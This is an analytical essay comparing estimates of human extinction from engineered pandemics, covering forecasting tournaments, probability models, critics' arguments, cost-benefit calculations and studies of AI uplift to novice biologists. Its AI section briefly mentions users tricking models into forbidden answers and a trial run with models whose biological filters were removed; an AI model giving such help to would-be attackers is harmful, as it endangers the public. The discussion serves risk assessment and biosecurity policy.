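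Millett and Snyder-Beattie apply this to an attack that kills more than five billion people:

(5 billion)<sup>−0.5</sup> ≈ 0.000014

They assume one attack a year. As in Model 2, they also need a probability that the disaster becomes permanent, and here they guess 10%. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> a year, or about 1 in 700,000.

The exponent of 0.5 has some basis in data, but the data include no event with anywhere near five billion deaths. The Aum Shinrikyo attack on the Tokyo subway, one of the largest on record, had thousands of casualties. The estimate is also very sensitive to the exponent. An exponent of 0.6 would make the estimated risk about nine times lower.

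The rate of one attack a year is also on the high side, because the formula treats every attack as killing at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in Gryphon's list killed anyone. If Millett and Snyder-Beattie had counted only fatal attacks, their result would have been about 40 times lower, roughly 0.0003% per century.

A second version of Model 3 uses 97 wars fought between 1820 and 1997. The exponent for wars is 0.41, which implies that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than five billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons would be responsible for a death toll that high, and a 10% chance that extinction would follow:

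0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> a year

Wars are better recorded than biological attacks, but both 10% figures are guesses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie defend the first by noting that states have used or developed biological weapons during every great-power conflict since 1900. The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data, because fewer than five billion people were alive for most of the period the data cover.

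Models 2 and 3 both leave out technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the main source of future danger. They excluded it because any number for it would have been even more contentious. This omission accounts for much of the difference between their estimates and Ord's, which includes his expectations about biotechnology. The models are still useful for showing how low a figure one can get from past accidents and attacks, but they can't establish whether the future will resemble the past.

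Yearly and century figures are easy to mix up. Aird's database lists Model 2's annual risk as up to 8 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, but that is the upper figure for a century. The correct upper figure for a year is a hundred times smaller.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The XPT was the most elaborate attempt so far to get such estimates from people. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about dozens of future events. The superforecasters had a measured record of accurate short-term predictions. The experts came from universities, research laboratories, and organisations working on existential risk.

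Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. The organisers then put them into teams with differing views, where they could read each other's forecasts and try to change each other's minds. The organisers also offered prizes for persuasive arguments.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for many decades, so the organisers also used a method called reciprocal scoring. Each participant predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored best. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts, people with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Higher scores might reflect better judgement, but they might also reflect familiarity, since the superforecasters did better mainly at predicting one another and are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts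 together.

The table gives the median answers for 2100. Those for catastrophe and extinction come from the later of two separate surveys, held before and after the contest.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.01% | 1% |
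| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Natural pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The two groups disagree more as the outcome gets worse. The experts' estimate is about four times the superforecasters' for an engineered pathogen that kills at least 10% of humanity, and 100 times theirs for one that causes extinction. The experts' medians imply that about one in three catastrophes that pass the 10% threshold would lead to extinction, while the superforecasters' imply about one in 80. This calculation is rough because the median of each answer may come from a different person. But it suggests that the groups disagree more about whether anyone would survive a catastrophic engineered pandemic than about whether one will happen.

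The expert figures for catastrophe and extinction come from very few people. Fourteen of the 80 experts specialised in biological risk, and only seven of them completed the final survey. Among the fourteen, Williams counts eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two doctors and one professor, with some people in more than one category. Only one worked in synthetic biology. Williams warns that the group doesn't represent biosecurity specialists in general, partly because the organisers deliberately recruited people interested in existential risk.

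The superforecasters' figure comes from a larger sample, but their median for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell by about a factor of ten between the first survey and the last. The biorisk experts' median rose slightly over the same period. Half of these experts had dropped out by the last survey, so the rise may reflect which ones stayed.

For natural pandemics, the participants could start from the historical record. Several teams estimated that pandemics killing more than 1% of humanity within five years had occurred at a rate of about 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 21% to 24% chance of one in the 78 years to 2100. Both groups gave much lower probabilities, mostly because they expected modern medicine to help.

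Forecasters had no comparable history for engineered pathogens. Most teams counted only confirmed attacks, which gave a past rate of zero for most questions. Forecasters also disagreed about how hard it would be to make a pathogen that was both deadly and contagious enough, and many doubted that states or terrorists would find such a weapon useful.

The experts' answers about particular causes are hard to reconcile with their estimate for extinction. They expected 0.5 laboratory escapes with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, while the superforecasters expected 0.68. The figures can be fractions because a panel will judge how likely each outbreak is to have come from a laboratory. The experts expected more biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, 3.4 compared with 2. But for attacks that kill more than 100,000 people, the experts' median was zero, while the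 superforecasters expected about 0.19 in total.

The experts expected fewer very large attacks, yet they thought extinction much more likely. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their views on particular causes. The experts might also have been thinking of causes that the questions left out, such as an AI that releases a pathogen, or they might have expected most of the danger after 2050. Without written reasons, we can't tell which explanation is right.

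### Biological risk compared with AI and nuclear war

The tournament gives only limited support to the claim that engineered pandemics are among the greatest threats. The organisers asked about three human-made dangers, and Williams reports that every group thought biological risk the least likely to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians for 2100:

| Cause | At least 10% of humanity dead | Extinction |
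|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

Pathogens rank third for both outcomes, though only just behind AI for catastrophe. They rank above other natural hazards, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions.

Williams's statement doesn't seem to hold for every group of specialists. The biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction, while a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes a median of 0.55% for nuclear war among the nuclear experts. Each panel judged its own subject, so this comparison doesn't show how any one group would rank the two risks.

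Ord considers engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Engineered pandemics share second place on Ord's list with human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen, at 1 in 30 each. He puts all existential risks together at 1 in 6, and engineered pandemics account for about a fifth of that.

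In the 2008 survey, engineered pandemics ranked below AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (5% each) but above nuclear war (1%).

Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* identified 17 grave threats to health between now and 2100, two of them with "extinction potential". According to Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*, those two are nuclear war and the malicious use of AI. Pandemics and biological weapons are among the other 15.

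Hi-News.ru's *Что может уничтожить человечество до 2100 года* (2026) adds that the commission considers extinction unlikely but too serious to ignore. The commission's list is therefore closer to the XPT than to Ord. However, the categories may overlap, because someone might use AI to build a biological weapon.

### Why the figures differ so much

The estimates differ partly because they refer to different outcomes. A person could, without contradiction, give a high probability of existential catastrophe and a low probability of extinction. But it is hard to say how much of the spread this explains, because Metaculus's threshold was much easier to meet than the XPT's, yet its figure is lower than that of the XPT's biorisk experts.

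Guesses about what would follow a very deadly pandemic differ even more. Pamlin and Armstrong's figures imply a 1 in 50,000 chance that a pandemic past their threshold would end in extinction or permanent collapse. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use 1 in 10,000 for a pandemic caused by research and 1 in 10 for an attack that has already killed five billion people. These numbers are for disasters of very different sizes, so they don't contradict one another. But none of them comes from observation, and changing any one of them would change the resulting estimate by the same factor.

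The estimates also depend on who was asked. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider existential risk a priority. People who already worry about extinction may be more willing to spend months forecasting it.

The experts were also more likely to drop out of the tournament (51% against 19%). One reader of the announcement suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to unconventional ideas, which would affect their answers. The organisers did not measure this openness.

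A person's general outlook also seems to influence their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. The evidence for each risk is separate, so some people may simply be more pessimistic than others. Alternatively, those who gave higher estimates may share a reasonable belief about how easily civilisation could collapse from any cause.

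Agreement between estimates can be misleading, because many of the researchers know each other's work. Aird warns that his database contains few truly independent figures. Pamlin and Armstrong, for example, name Bostrom, Ord and Snyder-Beattie in their acknowledgements. We should therefore not treat the figures from Ord, the 2008 survey and the XPT's experts, all between 1% and 4%, as three separate confirmations.

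In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that people gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less vulnerable to this effect, because most experts already had an opinion and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could be large compared with the disagreements in the tournament.

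The institute checked the forecasters' track record in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), after 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the record does little to settle which group to trust. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

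The institute also found no link between accuracy on these short-term questions and estimates of long-term risks such as extinction. So the superforecasters' record is not a good reason to prefer their 0.01% to the experts' 1%, and the experts' knowledge has not yet led to better predictions either.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of argument barely changed either group's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. Several participants blamed hasty comments, feedback that took more than a week, and teams too large for people to get to know one another.

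More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, which may show whether people who forecast well over eight years view extinction differently from those who don't. The extinction estimates will remain untested, because a century without a catastrophe would be the most likely result whether the true risk was 1 in 30 or 1 in 500,000.

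## Are the high estimates exaggerated?

Nobody can yet test these estimates against events, so critics have examined the reasoning behind them. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that Ord offers far too little support for his estimate of 1 in 30. James Fodor argues that several unlikely things would all have to happen before a pandemic could cause extinction, and his own estimate is about 17,000 times lower than Ord's. People also disagree about whether governments need a high estimate to justify spending more on prevention.

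### How much evidence does Ord give?

In his essay on the pandemics chapter of *The Precipice*, Thorstad looks for anything that would support such a high estimate. He accepts most of the facts Ord presents, but so do people who think the risk is tiny, so the facts alone can't explain why Ord's estimate is so much higher. Thorstad also points out that probabilities can be arbitrarily small. A risk could be one in ten billion, so even an estimate of 1 in 10,000 needs an argument.

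Ord concludes from past laboratory leaks that even laboratories with the highest safety rating aren't secure enough for pathogens that could cause a pandemic as bad as the 1918 influenza. Thorstad replies that nobody thinks such a pandemic would have a 1 in 30 chance of permanently ending civilisation. He adds that a thousand-page assessment of gain-of-function research, which the US government commissioned, modelled no outcome worse than 80 million deaths and never mentioned existential risk.

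Thorstad accuses Ord of choosing only the frightening details about state weapons programmes. Ord tells readers that the Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories, but not how little it achieved. Thorstad quotes a weapons specialist who concluded that after 20 years the Soviet Union still had no biological weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. One reader objected that the most dangerous work would also have been the most secret. The specialist had made a similar caveat, that the assessment relied on what is known about the civilian side of the programme. This makes the evidence weaker than it first sounds.

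On the last point, the spread of biotechnology, Thorstad cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect any bioterrorist attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than in the usual scenarios. Ord ends his case on this point with two questions about what will happen once members of a group like Aum Shinrikyo are able to cause a pandemic. Thorstad answers that questions aren't arguments, and that Ord needed to show that such groups will soon be able to cause one.

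Steven Byrnes, replying to the essay, thought this standard was impossible to meet. Ord's estimate covers a whole century, and amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, but nobody can have empirical evidence about 2085 yet. For the same reason, he argued, the failures of Soviet scientists in the 1980s are weak evidence of what a state could do decades from now. Vasco Grilo, who had reposted Thorstad's essay, answered that history can still help. For example, researchers could examine how the number of laboratory accidents has changed as sequencing became cheaper, then project the trend forward. He also noted that vaccines and protective equipment will improve as the dangers grow.

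Byrnes is right that the past can't show a future technology to be safe, though the same is true of showing it to be dangerous. His reply weakens Thorstad's evidence for a low estimate but provides no evidence for a high one. Anyone who accepts it should be less confident in every estimate, including Ord's.

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on Ord partly because he says most experts are deeply sceptical of such a high risk. Several readers doubted that claim about experts. One checked his citations and found two papers with seven authors between them, plus a panel of four. Another complained that Thorstad had mentioned the fall in the superforecasters' estimate during the XPT but not the rise in the biorisk experts' estimate to 1%, about a third of Ord's. Thorstad considers the experts' scepticism uncontroversial, but neither his few sources nor the XPT's seven specialists are enough to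 show what the whole field believes.

Thorstad's main complaint doesn't depend on a consensus, because anyone who publishes a figure of 1 in 30 should be able to explain why it isn't 1 in 300. However, the high estimates could be right even if the arguments for them are weak. Thorstad gives no probability of his own in the essay, and says only that leading estimates of 1% to 3.3% seem "a bit too high".

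### Fodor's five conditions

Fodor calculates a probability of extinction by an engineered pandemic. He divides the event into five conditions and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have been met.

| Condition | Fodor's probability |
|---|---|
| A pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible | 1% |
| People become able to make it within a century | 10% |
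| Someone makes it and releases it | 20% |
| Public-health measures fail in every major country | 10% |
| Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late | 10% |

The total is the product of the five:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000

Fodor asks readers not to take these numbers very seriously. He thinks their advantage is that readers can see exactly where they disagree with him. Ord says his own estimate draws on more than his book sets out, so readers can't do the same with it.

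Multiplying the chances of several conditions can give a small result even when no single condition is unlikely. If, to use invented numbers, five conditions each have a 50% chance, the chance that all of them hold is 3.1%. If each has a 30% chance, it is 0.24%. To reach 1 in 30 by Fodor's method, a person would have to think that Fodor's five conditions were, on average, about as likely as not.

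But multiplication can also make a risk look far too small if the conditions share a cause. Imagine that three conditions must hold, and that all of them depend on whether attack has outpaced defence. With invented numbers again, suppose there is a 10% chance that it has, in which case each condition has an 80% chance. Otherwise each has a 5% chance. The overall chance of any one condition is then 12.5%. Someone who treats the three as independent will calculate:

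0.125 × 0.125 × 0.125 ≈ 0.2%

The correct method is to work out each case separately and then combine them:

(0.1 × 0.8<sup>3</sup>) + (0.9 × 0.05<sup>3</sup>) ≈ 5.1%

The first answer is about 26 times too low because almost all the risk comes from the case in which everything goes wrong together.

Fodor tries to avoid this error by estimating each probability assuming the earlier conditions hold, but this is hard to do consistently. By the fourth condition, the reader has to imagine that someone has released a pathogen capable of causing extinction. A 10% chance that public-health measures would fail everywhere seems low in that case. If they did fail everywhere, medical researchers would probably be struggling too.

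Raising the last two probabilities to 50% each makes the total 1 in 20,000, which is 25 times Fodor's figure but still more than 600 times lower than Ord's. If the first probability also rises from 1% to 50%, the total becomes 1 in 400. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether such a pathogen is possible, which is the question specialists are least willing to discuss in public.

A chain of conditions can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Fodor estimates the risk of extinction, while Ord's figure includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects a definition that equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. On a broader definition, a pandemic too mild to meet Fodor's first condition could still be an existential catastrophe. But this can't account for much of the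 gap between the two figures, since Ord thinks civilisation would recover from most collapses.

### The obstacles to extinction

Critics often begin with how many people would have to die for humanity to go extinct. Fodor assumes that about 7,000 survivors would be enough to continue the species, so a pandemic and its consequences would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity. He notes that the deadliest contagious disease he knows of falls far short of that. In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer writes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

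People in remote places would be more likely to survive, as would those who isolated themselves once they understood the danger. Immunity also varies, so some people might resist a disease that killed almost everyone else. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list these obstacles to extinction, along with the chance that doctors would detect the disease and find a cure. They agree that these are good reasons to expect a very small risk, but don't think the obstacles reduce it to zero.

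Fodor adds that one country with a successful response would be enough to prevent extinction, even if every other country failed. He also thinks Ord overlooks the benefits of cheaper biotechnology. More people could misuse it, but many more would use it to detect and treat disease, and far more effort already goes into medical research than into attempts to cause harm. Death rates from infectious disease in the United States fell by about 90% during the twentieth century. That decline is encouraging about natural diseases, but it doesn't show how well medicine would cope with an attack.

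Critics also doubt that a government would want such a weapon. Ord and others have suggested that a weak state might keep one as a deterrent, but Fodor thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A state can prove that it has nuclear weapons by testing one, and its enemies have no good defence against them. But it would struggle to prove that it had a uniquely deadly pathogen without revealing enough for other countries to prepare countermeasures.

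Many of the XPT's forecasters reasoned similarly. Williams reports that they considered biological weapons expensive, hard to develop and impossible to aim, with no past example of an effective one. They asked why a state or terrorist group would bother with them when it had other weapons without these problems. Some teammates disagreed, arguing that indiscriminate harm might appeal to a state without nuclear weapons or to a group that wanted to kill everyone. Several thought it would be easier to create a dangerous pathogen than to defend against one.

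The forecasters doubted the military value of biological weapons but still expected some states to pursue them. The superforecasters' median forecast was that seven countries would be thought to have active biological weapons programmes by 2050, and the biorisk experts' median was 10.5. States may therefore pursue weapons that seem to make little strategic sense, although a programme need not aim at anything close to extinction.

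These written reasons all concern smaller disasters, because the organisers did not ask forecasters to explain their extinction forecasts. We can guess that the same doubts explain the superforecasters' 0.01%, but that number has no more published reasoning behind it than Ord's.

A 2025 RAND report led by Vermeer gives some support to each side. The study examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, climate change or disease. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI would conclusively cause extinction, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The team concluded that extinction through disease would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident, but was possible.

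This supports the critics on how hard extinction would be and suggests that laboratory leaks add little to the risk. But the team began as sceptics and still judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, which counts against Fodor's 1% for his first condition. The study does not help in estimating the probability of extinction, because Vermeer and his colleagues doubted the value of such figures and asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

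Defenders of higher estimates can also reply, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie do, that uncertainty tends to raise a very low estimate. Someone who is 99% confident in Fodor's 1 in 500,000 but gives a 1% chance to Ord's 1 in 30 should estimate the risk at about 1 in 3,000. This is a good reason not to rely on the lowest estimates, but the result is still only a hundredth of Ord's figure.

### Can anyone check a secret argument?

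Thorstad says he has struggled to get effective altruists to tell him directly what the threat is supposed to be. He writes that he suggested taking their concerns to a government health agency, or even the CIA, for an independent assessment, but they refused. One of them told him it was understandable that he couldn't believe them if they wouldn't argue their case in detail.

Those who defend the high estimates have a serious reason for refusing to answer sceptics in detail, since doing so could help an attacker, as Ord fears. Sceptics face the same restriction, because explaining in detail why an attack would fail can also be dangerous.

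Outsiders can't tell whether a secret argument is strong or weak, so they can give it only as much weight as they give to the judgement of the people who have heard it. Those people may also have had few opportunities to hear informed objections. Junior researchers who can't examine senior researchers' reasoning tend to defer to them, and several people may then repeat one person's opinion as if they had reached it independently.

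Some parts of the claim can still be examined safely. The history of weapons programmes is largely public, as is the speed at which companies have developed vaccines. A forecaster can also divide an estimate into steps without describing any technique that would help an attacker. Ord does this for AI and nuclear war. He could do the same for engineered pandemics by estimating the chance of a release, the chance that it would kill most of humanity, and the chance that the survivors would never recover. Critics could then see which part of the estimate to question.

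Independent reviewers could read the parts of the evidence that really are dangerous in confidence and publish only their conclusion. This would work best if some of the reviewers began as sceptics, as Vermeer's team did.

Researchers sometimes decide that an open discussion is worth the risk. One group published a 300-page report on mirror biology, meaning possible organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. *moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* calls the report "tremendously helpful" in filling in the details of how such organisms might cause a global catastrophe. Its writer, who is not a biologist, had previously doubted that they could. This reaction shows that an outsider can engage with a frightening claim once its proponents explain it, though it doesn't prove that the report was right or that publishing it was wise.

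So secrecy makes the claim hard but not impossible to check. People who know the hidden arguments may be justified in believing them, but everyone else has little reason to accept 1 in 30 over a much lower figure until Ord breaks his estimate into parts or an independent review supports it.

### What is a small reduction in risk worth?

Fodor thinks the size of the estimate matters because money is limited. If one threat is a hundred times greater than another, governments should divide their efforts differently. He also notes that people have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times, so exaggeration could make the public less willing to listen. Ord gives the same warning about exaggeration in his book.

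A lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean that governments should do less, however. Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculate risks hundreds of times lower than Ord's and still conclude that preventing extinction is a bargain. They estimate the cost of saving one year of life as:

C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of a measure, and N is the number of disasters expected in a century without it. L is the years of life lost in each disaster, and R is the share of the risk that the measure removes.

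Millett and Snyder-Beattie give the example of a programme to bring health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards, which they expect to cost about $250 billion over a century. The World Bank had estimated that better health systems would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume the programme would reduce existential risks by only 1%, because they expect medicine to be much less effective against a deliberate attack of that kind.

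For the terrorism version of their Model 3, N is 0.00014, or one extinction in about 7,000 centuries. For L, they round their estimate of the life that extinction would prevent to 10<sup>16</sup> years. The programme would therefore save, on average:

0.00014 × 10<sup>16</sup> × 0.01 = 14 billion years of life

Dividing $250 billion by 14 billion years of life gives about $18 per year. The paper estimates that the same programme would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million per year of life when used against disasters that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people, even assuming that one happens every century and that the programme removes 20% of the risk.

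Almost all of this difference comes from L, so people who give little weight to the distant future will get a very different answer. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount future benefits by 5% a year, the $18 rises to about $190,000. They note that healthcare spending in rich countries usually counts as reasonable below $100,000 per year of healthy life, so on this version of Model 3 the money would do more good in ordinary healthcare.

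Their higher estimates still pass this test. At the same discount rate, a 2% risk of extinction per century gives a cost of $1,300, and a 0.05% risk gives $52,000. The cost reaches $100,000 only when the risk falls to about 0.026% per century, so their results imply a much lower threshold than the one they state, which is 0.0001 a year, or about 1% per century. Converted to a full century, the XPT experts' estimate is 1.3%, about 50 times the 0.026% threshold, while the superforecasters' is 0.013%, or half of it. For a government that cares mainly about the near future, whether extinction risk alone justifies the programme could depend on which group is right.

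Better health systems would also save people from ordinary diseases, which this calculation leaves out. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie don't recommend spending hundreds of billions of dollars based on their figures. They want more research into the risk first.

### Thorstad's objection about other risks

Even people who care greatly about the distant future may find the $18 figure too optimistic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that if humanity avoids extinction by disease, it will survive for another million years. Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that something else might destroy humanity first, a possibility he calls background risk.

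If the total existential risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to last only about five more centuries. With a population of ten billion, that is 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> years of life, 1/2,000 of the number in the original calculation. Thorstad also assumes a programme today would reduce biological risk only in this century, since we have little control over what happens thousands of years from now. The table shows how these changes affect the same version of Model 3.

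| Total existential risk | Years of life at stake | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, as in the original calculation | 10<sup>16</sup> | $18 |
| 1% per century | 10<sup>14</sup> | $1,800 |
| 20% per century | 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> | About $35,000 |

For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, based on figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Once he includes background risk, biosecurity no longer looks like a better use of a donor's money in this example. But $35,000 is well below the $100,000 benchmark for healthcare in rich countries, so a government might reasonably pay it.

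If this objection is right, pessimism like Ord's weakens the case for preventing a catastrophe now, because humanity gains less by surviving if the future is also dangerous. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6. If every later century were equally dangerous, preventing one catastrophe would gain humanity only a few hundred years on average.

Ord answers that the danger won't last. He argues that humanity can't survive many centuries at this level of risk, so it will either destroy itself or bring the risk down to a sustainable level. Philosophers use the name "time of perils hypothesis" for the view that risk is high now but will soon fall permanently. Even a modest chance that it is true restores much of the value. If there were a 10% chance that humanity would be almost perfectly safe after this century, the cost in the example would be about $180.

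Nobody can show that such a fall in risk is likely. The risk would have to drop enormously and stay low for thousands of centuries, and Thorstad has argued elsewhere that this is hard to reconcile with a high risk today. Anyone who relies on the value of the distant future therefore needs a view about how safe later centuries will be, as well as an estimate of the risk in this one.

### The case from people alive now

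Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think governments can avoid this dispute by using ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would count the lives that prevention would save in the near future, and value them as the US government does when it assesses road safety. They object to the argument from future generations because, if losing the future would be overwhelmingly bad, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for minuscule reductions in risk. They add that voters would never accept this.

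They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, whether or not humanity recovers. They propose a range of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They think these would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they value the benefit as follows:

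1. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so the measures would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.

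About 79% of that benefit, or $510 billion, would go to Americans already alive. The measures would therefore be worth their cost even without counting future generations or people in other countries.

This argument doesn't depend on how often a catastrophe would lead to extinction, the point forecasters disagree on most, but it still depends on the high estimates. Shulman and Thornley start from a total risk of about 1.85% per decade, which they calculate from Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war. If the true risk were ten times lower and the measures removed the same share of it, the benefit would fall to about $65 billion, far less than the cost.

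Those assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more reasonable. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost, so they would still exceed it if the risk were a tenth as large. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of preventing smaller disasters. But it combines three threats, so it doesn't show that the measures against pandemics would be worth their cost on their own.

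The effect of the measures may be the least certain number. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The answer is a judgement about policies nobody has tried on this scale, and past biosecurity spending gives some reason for caution.

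In a comment on Thorstad's essay, Peeter Laas, who advised a European government on biotechnology for 13 years, estimated that the United States had spent $40 to $50 billion on anthrax research since 2001, although only a few people there catch the disease each year. He thinks such research increases the danger by putting deadly agents in more laboratories, and notes that the 2001 anthrax letters used a strain from a US Army institute. Jeff Kaufman, who is much more worried about engineered pandemics, replied that he also considers much past biosecurity work harmful. He wants governments to choose better measures rather than just spend more on the old ones.

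## How has AI changed the estimates?

Almost all the estimates described so far were made before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models, AI systems that are trained on huge amounts of text and now outscore most specialists on many written biology tests. Some researchers fear that these models will let people with little training make a dangerous pathogen. Others think good advice removes only one obstacle, and not the hardest one.

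They disagree about uplift, meaning how much better a person performs with a tool than without it. Since 2025, researchers have asked forecasters how AI uplift would change the risk of an epidemic, and have tried to measure that uplift in a laboratory. The forecasts concern epidemics that kill 100,000 people or more, so they bear only indirectly on extinction.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

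The largest survey of expert opinion is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 superforecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert's answer was 0.3%.

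The participants then considered thirteen scenarios in which AI reached a particular level of ability by early 2026. In one, a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. If that happened, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the earlier estimate. Some of the other scenarios had a similar effect, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

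Most participants did not expect a model to match the top team on the test until after 2030. When the institute ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The institute thinks models had probably also reached a second of the thirteen levels, the one for long written answers about biological threats.

By the earlier formula for converting yearly risks into longer-term ones, a constant 0.3% a year gives about a 20% chance of at least one such epidemic between now and 2100, and 1.5% a year gives about 67%. These chances are much higher than Ord's 1 in 30, but they are for a far smaller disaster, so someone could accept the 67% and still think extinction almost impossible. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000, and Covid-19 has about 70 times as many recorded deaths.

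The experts also expected safeguards to work well. They imagined that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, which raised their median forecast to 1.25% a year. It fell back to 0.4% if two further things were true:

- AI companies kept their most advanced models under their own control and stopped users from tricking them into giving forbidden answers.
- The law required companies that make DNA to order to check both orders and customers.

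The safeguards would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. However, the experts had to assume that the safeguards were in place and effective. The first safeguard does not apply to a model that its developer has published for anyone to download.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, separately estimates the risk of epidemics started by a lone attacker. If AI gave substantial help to science graduates, the yearly risk might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 more deaths a year on average. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra risk gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so this model too mostly covers disasters smaller than Covid-19. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, though all were very uncertain.

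### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model that scores well on a written test may still be unable to help a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on this so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

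Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that stood in for parts of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody trained them in anything except safety. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

A gap of one person could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, and on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members succeeded. Hong and colleagues later combined the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate is 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered novices slightly or helped them considerably, but they probably didn't transform what novices could do.

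So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that at the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

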